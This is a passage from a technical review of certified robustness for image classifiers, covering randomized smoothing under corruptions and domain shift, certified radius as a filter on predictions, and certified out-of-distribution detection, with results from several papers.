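*Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) describes a classifier built from an image generator trained to remove noise. It assigns the class for which the generator best reconstructs the noisy image. With smoothing and no extra training data, it reached a still higher certified accuracy of 70.7% at a Euclidean radius of 0.5. This radius is larger than the 0.435 needed to cover 2/255, so certified accuracy at 2/255 is at least 70.7%.

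Both results could exceed 67.49% by chance, so neither alone shows that the population figure does. The 95% sampling error is about ±0.9 points for the 10,000 images in the 2019 test and ±3.9 points for the 512 images in the 2024 test. Salman and colleagues also chose their best network by its test result, which could have inflated it. The example with a gap between the classes is stronger evidence against the ceiling, because a classifier exceeds the formula's limit there with no sampling involved.

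## Certified accuracy measured on shifted images

Certified accuracy varies even without drift. It depends on which images are in the test set and on the random seed, the number that sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training images. A drop in certified accuracy on foggy images or at a new hospital is evidence of drift only if it is larger than this variation.

### Sampling error

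Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average over n independent test images can lie from its true value. The measured certified accuracy is off by t or more with a probability of at most 2 · exp(−2nt²). Setting this probability to 5% gives

t = √(log(40) / (2n))

which is 13.6 percentage points either way for 100 images, 6.1 for 500, 4.3 for 1,000 and 1.4 for 10,000. The last figure is larger than the ±0.9 points given earlier, which came from a normal approximation, because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any true value and any sample size.

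A drift test compares two measured accuracies, each with sampling error. For two independent sets of n images, the limit on the error in the difference is √(log(40)/n), or 8.6 points with 500 images in each set. Distinguishing a measured five-point drop from no drop takes about 1,500 images per set. Comparing clear and foggy versions of the same photographs usually takes fewer images, because many are easy or hard in both versions.

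### Variation between random seeds

In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in their seed. They ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per image. Across the networks, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At a maximum-norm budget of 0.007, α,β-CROWN certified an average of 54.3% of images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. This figure is a certification rate rather than certified accuracy, because it doesn't use labels.

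All ten networks were tested on the same 100 images, so the choice of images can't explain why their certification rates differ. A likelier reason is that each network's certified radii are similar across images. The average certification rate fell from 81.6% at a budget of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008. If one network's radii cluster just below 0.007 and another's just above it, almost none of the images will be certified for the first network at that budget and almost all will be for the second, even though their typical radii hardly differ.

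In the second test, the networks sorted photographs of the surface of Mars by whether they show frost. The standard deviation was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on the budget. Le and Cao also split each test set into two halves of 50 images to see whether a seed that did well on one half also did well on the other. The correlation was at least 0.97 on MNIST but as low as 0.31 on the Mars images.

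The correlation may be weak largely because the samples are small. With 50 images, a certification rate near 60% can vary by about seven points by chance, which is as much as most of the Mars networks differed from one another. Ten networks are also too few to estimate a correlation precisely. The 95% confidence interval around 0.31 runs from about −0.4 to 0.8.

Le and Cao compared their deviations with the gains reported in 11 papers on certified robustness, which were at most 9.85 points, and concluded that such gains are probably unconvincing. But they used ordinary training, and most of those papers are about networks trained to be certifiable. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (*CTBENCH*, 2025) ran six certified training methods with three seeds each on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and the standard deviation of certified accuracy never exceeded 0.7 points. Seed variance is therefore unlikely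 to explain a five-point gain from certified training, but it could explain a gain of a few tenths of a point.

### Fifteen corruptions of CIFAR-10

Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021) report the most detailed measurements of certificates under drift in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*. They used CIFAR-10-C, a copy of the CIFAR-10 test set with 15 artificial corruptions at five levels of severity. For each combination of corruption and severity, they certified 500 images by randomized smoothing with σ = 0.25 and 100,000 noisy copies per image.

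The corruptions fall into three groups by spatial frequency. High-frequency corruptions, such as pixel noise and compression artefacts, change fine detail. Low-frequency ones, such as fog, change broad areas of the image. Blurs and elastic distortions fall in between. The table shows the average certified radius of a network trained with Gaussian noise, averaged over the five severities.

| Images | Average certified radius | Change from clean images |
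|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.461 | – |
| High-frequency corruptions | 0.435 | −6% |
| Mid-frequency corruptions | 0.353 | −23% |
| Low-frequency corruptions | 0.301 | −35% |
| of which brightness | 0.439 | −5% |
| of which snow | 0.394 | −15% |
| of which frost | 0.347 | −25% |
| of which fog | 0.187 | −59% |
| of which contrast | 0.137 | −70% |

The drops for fog and contrast are far too large to be sampling error. With σ = 0.25 and this many noisy copies, no radius can exceed 0.95, so Hoeffding's inequality gives an error of about ±0.06 for 500 images.

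Fog and contrast also account for the low-frequency group's poor result. The other three corruptions in that group average 0.393, better than the mid-frequency group. Frost damaged this network about as much as the blurs did, but it did more damage than the blurs to SmoothAdv and MACER, two networks with more elaborate training. Those two started from larger radii on clean images (0.519 and 0.539). All three networks lost about 21% of their average certified radius over the 15 corruptions.

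Sun, Mehra and colleagues quote several larger drops, which refer to different averages. In the text, they report 54% as the largest drop for low-frequency corruptions between clean images and the highest severity. In the caption of the corresponding graph, they give 56% for mid-to-low frequencies. In the introduction, they mention drops of 35% to 75% on low-frequency corruptions. The lower end matches the group average in the table, and the upper end is close to the figure for contrast alone.

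The losses were greater on ImageNet, with σ = 0.5 and 350 images per corruption and severity. The smoothed classifier's average certified radius fell by 57% over all corruptions, from 0.600 to 0.256. Under fog it fell by 98%, to 0.013.

### Why fog and low contrast shrink the radius

Sun, Mehra and colleagues attribute the pattern to the noise used in training. Gaussian noise has the same power at every frequency, but a natural image has most of its power at low frequencies, so relative to the image, the noise mainly disturbs fine detail. A network trained on noisy images learns to cope with this, probably by relying on coarse shapes and shading, which fog alters.

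In one test, researchers added a single wave pattern of fixed Euclidean size 4 to the images and measured the average certified radius for each frequency. The average radius stayed below 0.3 for low and middle frequencies with all three training methods, and was high for high frequencies. Since every pattern had the same size, the frequency itself must matter.

Halving the contrast also halves the distance between two images of equal average brightness, while σ stays the same. Certified neighbourhoods with different predictions can't overlap, so their radii have to shrink as the classes move closer together.

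Suppose the boundary between two classes is a plane that passes through a uniform grey image, and a photograph of the same average brightness lies 0.6 away from it. At σ = 0.25, 99.2% of the photograph's noisy copies fall on the correct side, and the certified radius is 0.6. Halving the contrast moves the photograph halfway towards grey, to a distance of 0.3. The prediction is still correct, but only 88.5% of the copies fall on the correct side and the radius drops to 0.3. Fog has a similar effect because it reduces the differences between pixels. Extra brightness mostly leaves those differences intact, which may be why it did so little harm.

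Accuracy can stay constant while distances between classes shrink, as in the example, so part of the loss in certified accuracy under fog and low contrast would remain even with a perfect classifier. Sun, Mehra and colleagues consider the drop a shortcoming of certified methods, because other robust networks keep a high accuracy on the same corrupted images.

### FourierMix

To make smoothed classifiers less sensitive to low frequencies, Sun, Mehra and colleagues developed a way of varying the training images called FourierMix. It works as follows:

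1. A Fourier transform splits the image into waves of different frequencies, each with an amplitude and a phase.
2. FourierMix multiplies each amplitude by a random factor close to 1 and adds a small random shift to each phase, so that every frequency changes by a similar proportion.
3. It turns the waves back into an image and blends the result with randomly rotated, shifted or stretched versions of the original.
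4. It repeats this three times and mixes the results with the original image.

They combined it with a consistency loss, which penalises the network if its predictions differ between altered and noisy copies of the same image. The table gives the average certified radius on CIFAR-10 with and without each part.

| Training | Clean | All 15 corruptions | Low-frequency | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
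| Noise only | 0.461 | 0.363 | 0.301 | 0.187 | 0.137 |
| Noise and a consistency loss | 0.535 | 0.439 | 0.346 | 0.235 | 0.185 |
| FourierMix without a consistency loss | 0.455 | 0.388 | 0.326 | 0.220 | 0.160 |
| FourierMix with a consistency loss | 0.535 | 0.460 | 0.384 | 0.275 | 0.220 |

FourierMix and a consistency loss together raised the average radius over all corruptions by 27%, but the consistency loss alone provided more than three quarters of that gain. FourierMix contributed more on low-frequency corruptions, where the consistency loss alone provided about half of the gain. Even with both, the radius under low contrast was 59% below the radius on clean images. On ImageNet, adding FourierMix to a consistency loss barely changed the average over all corruptions, but it tripled the radius under fog from 0.013 to about 0.04, which is still about 95% below the clean value.

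A gain on one set of corruptions may not carry over to another. AutoAugment, an older collection of image alterations, raised the average certified radius from 0.363 to 0.372 on the 15 corruptions but lowered it from 0.314 to 0.304 on a second set of ten. Sun, Mehra and colleagues suspect that AutoAugment's alterations resemble the first set too closely. FourierMix with the consistency loss reached an average certified radius of 0.419 on the second set.

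They also tried adapting a trained network to each corruption with 500 unlabelled corrupted images. Two standard methods lowered the average slightly, from 0.363 to 0.356 and 0.357. The smoothing proof requires a fixed network, so they had to adapt it once, before certification, and 500 images were probably too few for that.

### From photographs to sketches, and from one hospital to another

Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*. They used PACS, a data set with the same classes in four styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. They trained smoothed classifiers on some of the styles and certified them on one left out of training. The average certified radius fell by only about 6%.

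Robustness to noise carried over between styles. When Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 was added to images in the unseen style, a network trained without noise classified 21.2% of them correctly, compared with 68.7% for a network trained with noise. This explains why smoothing can still produce certificates in a new style.

The 6% figure may understate the loss. Alhamoud and colleagues describe the measure behind it as the average radius of correctly classified images. If they left misclassified images out of the average instead of counting them as zero, the figure doesn't include the drop in accuracy. With noise of 0.25 in training and testing, accuracy on noisy images fell from 91.4% in the familiar styles to 75.1% in the new one.

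The visual difference between styles did not predict how much certified accuracy fell. Photographs were the furthest from the other three styles by a common measure of distance between image sets, yet certified accuracy carried over best to them. When the certificate covered shifts of the image instead of pixel changes, the average radius was even higher on photographs than on the training styles. One possible reason is that the smoothed networks were pretrained on ImageNet photographs before training on PACS, as the networks in the attack experiments were.

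Alhamoud and colleagues also tested on Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of tissue from five hospitals, where the task is to detect tumours. They trained on images from four of the hospitals and certified on images from the fifth. Certified accuracy against pixel changes dropped four times as much as it had on PACS.

A hospital that checked only ordinary accuracy would miss most of this loss in robustness. In a related experiment with adversarial training, accuracy on unaltered tissue images fell from 95.3% at the familiar hospitals to 91.4% at the new one, while accuracy under a strong attack with a maximum-norm budget of 2/255 fell from 83.3% to 61.0%.

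### Networks trained with bound propagation

The certificates in these drift tests all come from randomized smoothing. Mao and colleagues measured the ordinary accuracy of networks with certified training based on interval bounds on corrupted images, but did not compute certificates for those images. They used MNIST-C, which applies 15 corruptions to handwritten digits, and networks trained for perturbation budgets of 0.1 and 0.3.

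Certified training often improved accuracy on corrupted digits compared with ordinary training, but it did worse when the image became brighter. On CIFAR-10-C, it again did worse under changes in brightness and contrast, but improved accuracy under blur, noise and pixelation. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the size of the change, since certified training protects the immediate neighbourhood of each image and a change in brightness moves every pixel at once. Raising all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 is a maximum-norm change of 0.1, more than three times 8/255, the largest perturbation size they used for that data set.

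Methods with higher certified accuracy on clean digits were not reliably more accurate on corrupted ones. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because the six methods had almost the same certified accuracy. It ranged from 98.21% to 98.52% at a budget of 0.1, and from 93.64% to 93.95% at 0.3. Deviations across seeds were as large as 0.21 points, so the methods' ranking is partly due to chance and can't predict much.

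### Why some shifts cost 6% and others 70%

The type of shift explains much of the difference. A sketch has strong lines and high contrast, so the classes can stay well separated despite the new style. Fog and low contrast push the images of different classes closer together. Pixel noise resembles the noise used in training, and on CIFAR-10 it reduced the smoothed network's average radius by only 3% to 9%.

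The training data also differed. Alhamoud and colleagues trained on several styles at once, which encourages reliance on features that don't depend on style. Sun, Mehra and colleagues trained their basic networks on clean CIFAR-10 photographs with added noise. Their gains from more varied training images also suggest that variety helps, although nobody has tested both kinds of training on both kinds of shift.

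The studies also measure different things. Brightening the images reduced the smoothed CIFAR-10 network's certified radius by 5%, while networks with certified training were less accurate than ordinary ones on brighter digits. The two results are compatible, and neither gives the certified accuracy of a bound-propagation network on brighter images.

### What the average certified radius hides

The average certified radius combines accuracy and stability in one number. A value of 0.30 could mean that a network classifies every image correctly with a radius of 0.30, or that it classifies half correctly with a radius of 0.60 and gets the rest wrong. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should stop using this metric.

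A classifier that always returns the same class can provably reach any average certified radius, given enough noisy copies per image. For example, suppose a test set is half cats and half dogs, and σ is 1. One classifier always answers "cat". Another is right on every image, but labels only 90% of each image's noisy copies correctly. With 100 noisy copies per image, the second classifier has the larger average certified radius, 0.756 against 0.750. With 200, the first leads by 0.913 to 0.909. With 100,000, the usual number, the first reaches about 1.9, while the second can't exceed 1.28.

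The reason is that the radius grows fastest when nearly all the copies already agree: at σ = 1, raising the share of agreeing copies, p_A, from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76. A network can therefore score higher by improving on easy images at the expense of hard ones. Sun, Mao and colleagues found this pattern in existing training methods, which had a higher average certified radius than plain training with noise but classified fewer CIFAR-10 images correctly. They then reached the highest average certified radius on CIFAR-10 with a method that discards hard images during training.

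The objection also applies to drift tests. If a corruption lowers p_A from 0.999 to 0.99 on every image, the average certified radius falls by 25%, but with σ = 0.25, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 doesn't change. The 23% loss under mid-frequency corruptions could be equally harmless, or the network may now misclassify many images. Sun, Mehra and colleagues deliberately report no accuracy for their smoothed networks, so we can't tell which from their averages.

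Sun, Mao and colleagues suggest publishing the whole distribution of p_A over the test images. Anyone can then calculate certified accuracy at any radius and see whether a loss comes from easy or hard images.

### A covariate shift created by the denoiser

Some smoothed classifiers create their own distribution shift. Ordinary pretrained classifiers do badly on noisy images, so many recent systems first pass each noisy copy through a denoiser, usually a diffusion model (an image generator trained to remove noise). The classifier then receives denoised images, which differ from the clean photographs it was trained on.

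Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, derive the size of the difference. If ε is the noise added to image x, in units of σ, and ε̂ is the denoiser's estimate of it, the denoised image is

x̂ = x + σ · (ε − ε̂)

A perfect estimate would return the original image, but any error remains in the image, multiplied by σ. In a test with 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between the original and the denoised image grew steadily with σ. Larger radii need a larger σ, so this error is greatest for the certificates that are meant to be strongest.

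The certificates remain valid because the smoothing proof applies to the denoiser and classifier as a single network. But if the classifier misclassifies denoised images, fewer of the noisy copies get the same label and the certified radius shrinks.

An earlier remedy was to add random noise to images, denoise them, and train the classifier on the results. Hedayatnia and colleagues instead look for noise that the denoiser handles badly. They start from random noise, change it in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss after denoising, and train the classifier on the resulting image. One such step per image was usually enough.

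On CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy over the earlier remedy from 57.0% to 62.8% at a Euclidean radius of 0.5 and from 42.8% to 46.6% at 1.0, but made no difference at 0.25. On ImageNet, it rose from 68% to 74% at 0.5 and from 22% to 29% at 3.0. The CIFAR-10 figures come from 500 images and the ImageNet figures from 100, so the ImageNet gains amount to six or seven images. These gains are consistent across radii, but each radius uses the same images, so the consistency adds little independent evidence. The method wasn't tested on foggy or otherwise corrupted photographs, which would differ from the images the denoiser was trained on.

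### New cameras, night and changing seasons

Natural drift often changes several things at once, and few tests compute certificates on such data. The hospital test by Alhamoud and colleagues is the clearest example. Their attack experiments also cover TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs taken by automatic cameras at different locations. At familiar locations, an adversarially trained network classified 71.6% of unaltered images correctly and 52.9% under attack at 2/255. At a new location, the figures were 27.5% and 4.0%, so no verifier could give this network a certified accuracy above 4.0% there at this attack size.

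*Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026), which doesn't involve certificates, reports that performance in camera-based driving fell by about 31% both from day to night and from rural to urban scenes, but by only 7% from dry weather to rain. The losses from separate changes didn't simply add up when the changes were combined. Performance fell by 28.6% with night and an urban setting together, slightly less than with either alone, but by 81.0% when a change from spring to summer was combined with one from day to night. Certified accuracy measured for each change separately may also be a poor guide to certified accuracy under their combination.

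*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) changes what the certificate covers, because a ball around an image matches natural variation poorly. Standard smoothing adds equal noise in every direction, including many in which real images never vary. The paper's method concentrates the noise on directions in which the data do vary. In principle, this could certify robustness to much larger natural changes than a ball can. But the directions come from the available data, so a classifier developed only on summer images would probably have no such certificate for snow.

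## Whether a certificate shows that a prediction is correct

When a classifier is in use, the operator sees the predicted class and whether the verifier issued a certificate, but has no label to check the prediction against. A certificate proves only that the prediction is stable under small changes to the image. It may still be evidence that the prediction is correct, because many wrong predictions lie close to a decision boundary, where a small change would alter them. The operator could accept certified predictions and send the rest to a person for review.

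### Certified traffic signs

Franco, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance*, tested how well such a filter works. They trained four small ReLU networks on ten classes of German traffic signs and ran a bound-propagation verifier on 4,800 test images at many maximum-norm budgets. For each budget they computed two rates:

true positive rate = certified correct predictions / all correct predictions

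false positive rate = certified wrong predictions / all wrong predictions

At a budget of zero, every image passes, so the true and false positive rates are both 100%. Both fall as the budget grows, and the filter is useful if the false positive rate falls faster.

In their numerical example, requiring a small radius reduced the share of images with an accepted correct prediction from about 90% to 80%, and the share with an accepted wrong prediction from 8% to 2%. The filter therefore accepted 89% of the correct predictions (the true positive rate) and 25% of the wrong ones (the false positive rate). The error rate among accepted predictions fell from about 8% to 2.4%, but a person would have to review about 16% of all images, most of which the network had classified correctly.

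The required radius can be very small. At a radius of about 0.003, which is less than one brightness step, the convolutional network with ordinary training made predictions that were certified and correct on about 75% of images, and certified but wrong on about 1%. Results were similar for certificates that cover small rotations or changes of scale instead of pixel changes.

The area under the curve (AUC) summarises the two rates over all budgets. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a larger certified radius than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 100% means perfect separation and 50% is no better than chance. A convolutional network trained on attacks reached 87.7%, and the ordinary one 85.7%. The larger of two fully connected networks was slightly more accurate than the smaller but had a lower AUC (75.8% against 81.4%). Franco and colleagues found the larger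 network harder to certify, so the filter depends on the verifier as well as the network.

*RAT* (2025) reports the same pattern on other datasets and architectures. Misclassified images had smaller estimated radii than correctly classified ones, and on many benchmarks the radius separated the two groups better than common confidence scores did.

The filter is less likely to catch systematic errors that a network has learned, such as classifying huskies as wolves, because the misclassified images may lie far from any decision boundary.

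### Blurred, rotated and shrunken signs

Franco and colleagues repeated the test on signs they had blurred, rotated by up to 30 degrees in either direction, or shrunk to between 10% and 100% of their original size. The table gives AUC and accuracy as percentages.

| Images | Trained on attacks: AUC | Accuracy | Ordinary training: AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87.7 | 90.8 | 85.7 | 92.7 |
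| Blurred | 82.4 | 85.7 | 79.7 | 91.7 |
| Rotated | 77.2 | 71.9 | 69.0 | 63.8 |
| Shrunken | 54.4 | 38.6 | 50.9 | 38.6 |

On shrunken signs, the certified radius is almost useless for telling whether a prediction is correct. The adversarially trained network lost more than half of its accuracy on these signs, while the radius's AUC for separating correct from incorrect predictions lost nearly nine tenths of its margin above 0.5, the value expected by chance. Filtering predictions by radius therefore fails when errors are more common and an operator most needs the filter.

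Franco and colleagues' conclusion that AUC falls in proportion to accuracy holds only roughly. Blur lowered the ordinary convolutional network's accuracy by one point and its AUC by six. The smaller fully connected network had a higher AUC on rotated signs than on blurred ones (70.4% against 66.9%), although its accuracy was 19 points lower on the rotated signs.

When a network's accuracy falls, its certified predictions are less likely to be correct, even if the true and false positive rates stay the same. If 89% of correct predictions and 25% of incorrect ones are certified, about 97% of certified predictions are correct when the network's accuracy is 90%. At 38.6% accuracy, 69% are correct. The operator can't calculate this percentage without knowing the network's accuracy on the new images, which requires labels.

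### Why a ReLU network certifies distant inputs

Some inputs belong to none of the classes, so every prediction for them is wrong. Franco and colleagues proved that a ReLU network will certify almost any input far enough from the training data. Their proof extends a result from *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018). They multiply all the pixel values of an image x by a growing factor β, which moves the input outwards along a ray.

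1. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the pixels. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can't return to it. The ray must therefore enter a last region and stay there.
2. In that region, the score of class k is β · (vₖ · x) + aₖ, where the weights vₖ and the offset aₖ are fixed. The class with the largest vₖ · x eventually wins, and its lead over every other class grows in proportion to β. Hein and colleagues concluded that the network's confidence approaches 100%.
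3. A pixel change of size ε can reduce this lead by at most a fixed multiple of ε, as long as the changed input stays in the region. For any fixed budget, the lead is eventually too large to overcome, and the input has a certificate.

In the two-pixel network from the first section, with the score ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + 2 · ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.5, scaling up the input (0.6, 0.3) increases its exact maximum-norm radius. The radius is 0.35 at the original input, 5.75 at ten times that input, (6, 3), and 59.75 at a hundred times.

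The theorem requires the whole ball of allowed changes to fit inside one linear region. At (6, 3), the nearest side of the region is 1.5 away, so the theorem covers a radius of only 1.5, although the network is robust to larger changes. On almost every ray, the last region widens with distance, so a ball of any fixed size eventually fits inside it. The exceptions are rays that run parallel to a side of the region, and regions in which two classes have identical weights.

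The more important limit is that pixel values are bounded. On a scale from 0 to 1, the input (6, 3) is not a valid image. The last valid point on its ray is (1, 0.5), where the radius is 0.75. Franco and colleagues measured a radius that grew linearly with β in a real network too, but they note that such inputs are unlikely in practice. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any valid image is far enough out to receive a certificate.

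Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise images until a CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1. After they clipped the pixels back to the valid range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images. They measured confidence, not certified radii, and a confident prediction can have a small radius.

### Images from unrelated datasets

Franco and colleagues also compared familiar images with valid images from unrelated datasets. In this test, a true positive is a certified familiar image and a false positive is a certified unfamiliar one, whatever class the network predicts. The AUC is then the probability that a familiar image has a larger certified radius than an unfamiliar one.

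They compare the certificates with standard detectors of unfamiliar images. One uses the network's confidence, which is its highest class probability. Another, the Mahalanobis detector, measures how far an image's internal features are from those of the training classes. The table gives some of the AUCs in per cent. KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters.

| Familiar images | Training | Unfamiliar images | Certified radius | Confidence | Mahalanobis |
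|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ordinary | KMNIST | 87.1 | 85.5 | 92.0 |
| MNIST | with random noise | KMNIST | 90.2 | 87.4 | 89.7 |
| MNIST | with outliers | KMNIST | 92.1 | 98.2 | 97.0 |
| Traffic signs | with random noise | CIFAR-100 | 62.7 | 62.6 | 64.0 |
| Traffic signs | on attacks | CIFAR-10 | 55.4 | 58.1 | 73.8 |
| Traffic signs | with outliers | CIFAR-10 | 18.9 | 97.9 | 97.8 |

Certificates matched the ordinary detectors in several cases and outperformed all four detectors on the digit network trained with noise. But they take far more computing time. Verifying 1,000 images on the largest network took about 20 minutes for each budget.

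The AUC of 18.9% in the last row means that the CIFAR-10 picture had a larger certified radius than the traffic sign in about four out of five pairs, which is the opposite of what an operator would want. This network was trained with outlier exposure, a method that adds unrelated images to the training set and pushes the network to give all classes equal probability on them.

Franco and colleagues regard this result as confirmation of their theorem, but the theorem concerns inputs far outside the pixel range that the CIFAR-10 pictures share with the signs. A more likely cause is that outlier exposure makes the scores nearly flat around unfamiliar images, as Franco and colleagues partly suggest. For example, an unfamiliar image whose leading score is ahead by 0.1, with a lead that changes at a rate of at most 1, has a radius of 0.1. A sign with a lead of 5 and a rate of 500 has a radius of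 only 0.01.

These images can be detected by their low confidence, because nearly flat scores also give every class a low probability. Franco and colleagues therefore recommend combining certificates with a separate detector, though they did not test the combination. Adding a detector would cause more rejections. If the detector accepts 95% of familiar images and the certificate independently accepts 89% of correct predictions, about 84% of correct predictions pass both.

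An ordinary detector protects against unfamiliar images only if nobody has tampered with them. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained with outlier exposure separated CIFAR-10 images from SVHN house numbers with an AUC of 97.6%. The AUC fell to 3.7% when an attack could change each pixel of the house-number images by up to 0.01.

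### Certifying low confidence

Bitterwolf and colleagues responded with a different kind of certificate, which proves that the network's confidence stays low everywhere within the budget of an unfamiliar image. Interval bound propagation gives an upper limit on the difference between every pair of class scores. If no score can exceed another by more than 1 and there are ten classes, the confidence is at most

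1 / (1 + 9 · e⁻¹) ≈ 23%

For one photograph of a chimpanzee, which belongs to no CIFAR-10 class, the classifier's confidence was proved to stay at or below 22.7% at a perturbation budget of 0.01. With ten classes, the lowest possible confidence in the predicted class is 10%.

During training, they minimised a bound of this kind on a large collection of web images, alongside the ordinary classification loss on familiar images. Some of the web images showed CIFAR-10 classes, and training the network to have low confidence on those also lowered its confidence on familiar images. They therefore applied the worst-case loss only to the easiest 80% of the web images in each batch.

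The guaranteed AUC measures the result as the share of pairs in which an unaltered familiar image has higher confidence than the proven limit for an unfamiliar one. On SVHN, a network trained this way had a guaranteed AUC of 98.1% against CIFAR-10 pictures at a budget of 0.03, and its accuracy of 96.3% was slightly above that of an ordinary network. For MNIST digits against handwritten letters, the AUC was 99.0% without perturbations, but the guaranteed AUC was only 3.3% at a budget of 0.3.

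Training for this certificate reduces accuracy less than training for the usual one, because the network's output can stay nearly constant around unfamiliar images. Around familiar images the network has to distinguish the classes, and the interval training of Gowal and colleagues, which certifies predictions on those images, reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 71.2% at a perturbation radius of 2/255.

### A separate certified detector

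Interval bounds become loose in deep networks, so Bitterwolf and colleagues had to use a fairly shallow one. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoided this restriction by training two networks. A small one estimates the probability q(x) that an image is familiar, and interval bounds certify only this network. The other is an ordinary classifier with class probabilities p(y | x). The combined output for K classes is

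q(x) · p(y | x) + (1 − q(x)) / K

Since p can't exceed 1, an upper limit on q also limits the combined confidence. With ten classes, if q stays below 20% for every perturbation within the budget, the combined confidence is at most 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 28%, whatever the classifier outputs.

The design also prevents high confidence far from the training data. Meinke and colleagues force all weights in the small network's last layer to be negative. The ReLU units feeding that layer never output negative numbers, and as an input moves outward along a ray, at least one of them normally grows without limit. The score for "familiar" then falls without limit, q approaches zero and every class probability approaches 1/K. The order of the classes doesn't change, because the second term adds the same amount to each. The predicted class can therefore still have a large certified radius, and the operator has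 to reject the prediction for its low confidence.

*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) keeps this small network and adds a denoiser in front of the classifier. This mainly helps with familiar images. With smoothing at σ = 0.12, the share of CIFAR-10 images with both a correct prediction and a positive certified radius rose from 33.9% to 82.8%. Each of these certificates requires 10,000 noisy copies of the image.

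Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, improved the verifier instead, so that it can prove low confidence for networks trained without regard to verification. Some units in their networks switch off at random on each run, and the bound applies to the average output. For the largest CIFAR-10 network, bound propagation alone guaranteed an AUC of 0%, and the new method guaranteed 29.5%. An attack reduced the AUC to 67.4%, so the true worst case lies between 29.5% and 67.4%. The perturbation budget was only 0.001, a quarter of a brightness step, and verifying a typical image took about seven minutes.

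### The price in accuracy

The table compares the four approaches on CIFAR-10. All figures are percentages, and the guaranteed AUCs use maximum-norm budgets.

| Source | Accuracy | Ordinary network | Budget | Unfamiliar images | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitterwolf and colleagues | 90.1 | 90.1 | 0.01 | SVHN | 38.0 |
| Meinke and colleagues | 95.0 | 95.0 | 0.01 | SVHN | 53.3 |
| Franco, Korth and colleagues | 95.5 | 95.0 | 0.01 | average of several sets | 59.5 |
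| Berrada and colleagues | unchanged | – | 0.001 | CIFAR-100 | 29.5 |

Bitterwolf and colleagues report almost no loss of accuracy because they compare their network with an ordinary one of the same design. The loss is about five points when their network is compared with the deeper one that Meinke and colleagues used. When Meinke and colleagues retrained Bitterwolf and colleagues' method with a different collection of outliers, its accuracy was 87.4%, nearly eight points lower than that of their own method.

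The denoiser didn't improve the guarantee for unfamiliar images. On the same sets, the method of Meinke and colleagues averaged 59.6%. Franco, Korth and colleagues also report a guaranteed AUC of 89.0% from smoothing, but it isn't a worst-case figure. They assign an unfamiliar image zero confidence if no class has more than half of the probability, even though a perturbation could raise it. They also score familiar images by an upper limit on their confidence, which makes the two groups look further apart.

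A guaranteed AUC near 50% is weak protection. Without an attack, the detector of Meinke and colleagues separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUC of 98.3%, so most of its performance in practice is not guaranteed. An operator also has to choose a threshold. With a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the bounds could not rule out that every unfamiliar image would be accepted after a perturbation of 0.01. The guarantees were stronger for larger photographs. On Restricted ImageNet, which contains only animals, the guaranteed AUC was 57.5% against flowers and 67.4% against aircraft, with no loss of accuracy.

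All the methods that train a detector also need a suitable set of outliers. Nobody can prove in advance that the bounds will be as tight on images unlike those in the set.

### Images certified in the wrong category

A detector's decision can be stable and wrong. *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2020) counts such cases for four networks that estimate how much evidence supports each prediction. The paper uses a threshold on this estimate to classify images as familiar or unfamiliar, then certifies the decision by randomized smoothing. CIFAR-10 is the familiar set and SVHN the unfamiliar one. The table gives the results in per cent for σ = 0.1 and networks trained without added noise or attacks.

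| Network | CIFAR-10 certified as familiar | CIFAR-10 certified as unfamiliar | SVHN certified as unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriorNet | 83.2 | 15.9 | 3.7 |
| PostNet | 23.6 | 74.9 | 99.3 |
| DDNet | 63.7 | 35.1 | 27.9 |
| EvNet | 53.2 | 43.0 | 54.9 |

Kopetzki and colleagues do not say which dataset the wrong decisions in the middle column come from, but it is almost certainly CIFAR-10, because the first two columns add up to nearly 100%.

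Between 96% and 99% of CIFAR-10 images received a certificate, whether or not the prediction was correct, so having a certificate was almost no evidence that a prediction was correct. The radius was slightly more informative. For three of the networks, the average radius was smaller for wrong predictions than for correct ones, but for PostNet both averages were 0.17.

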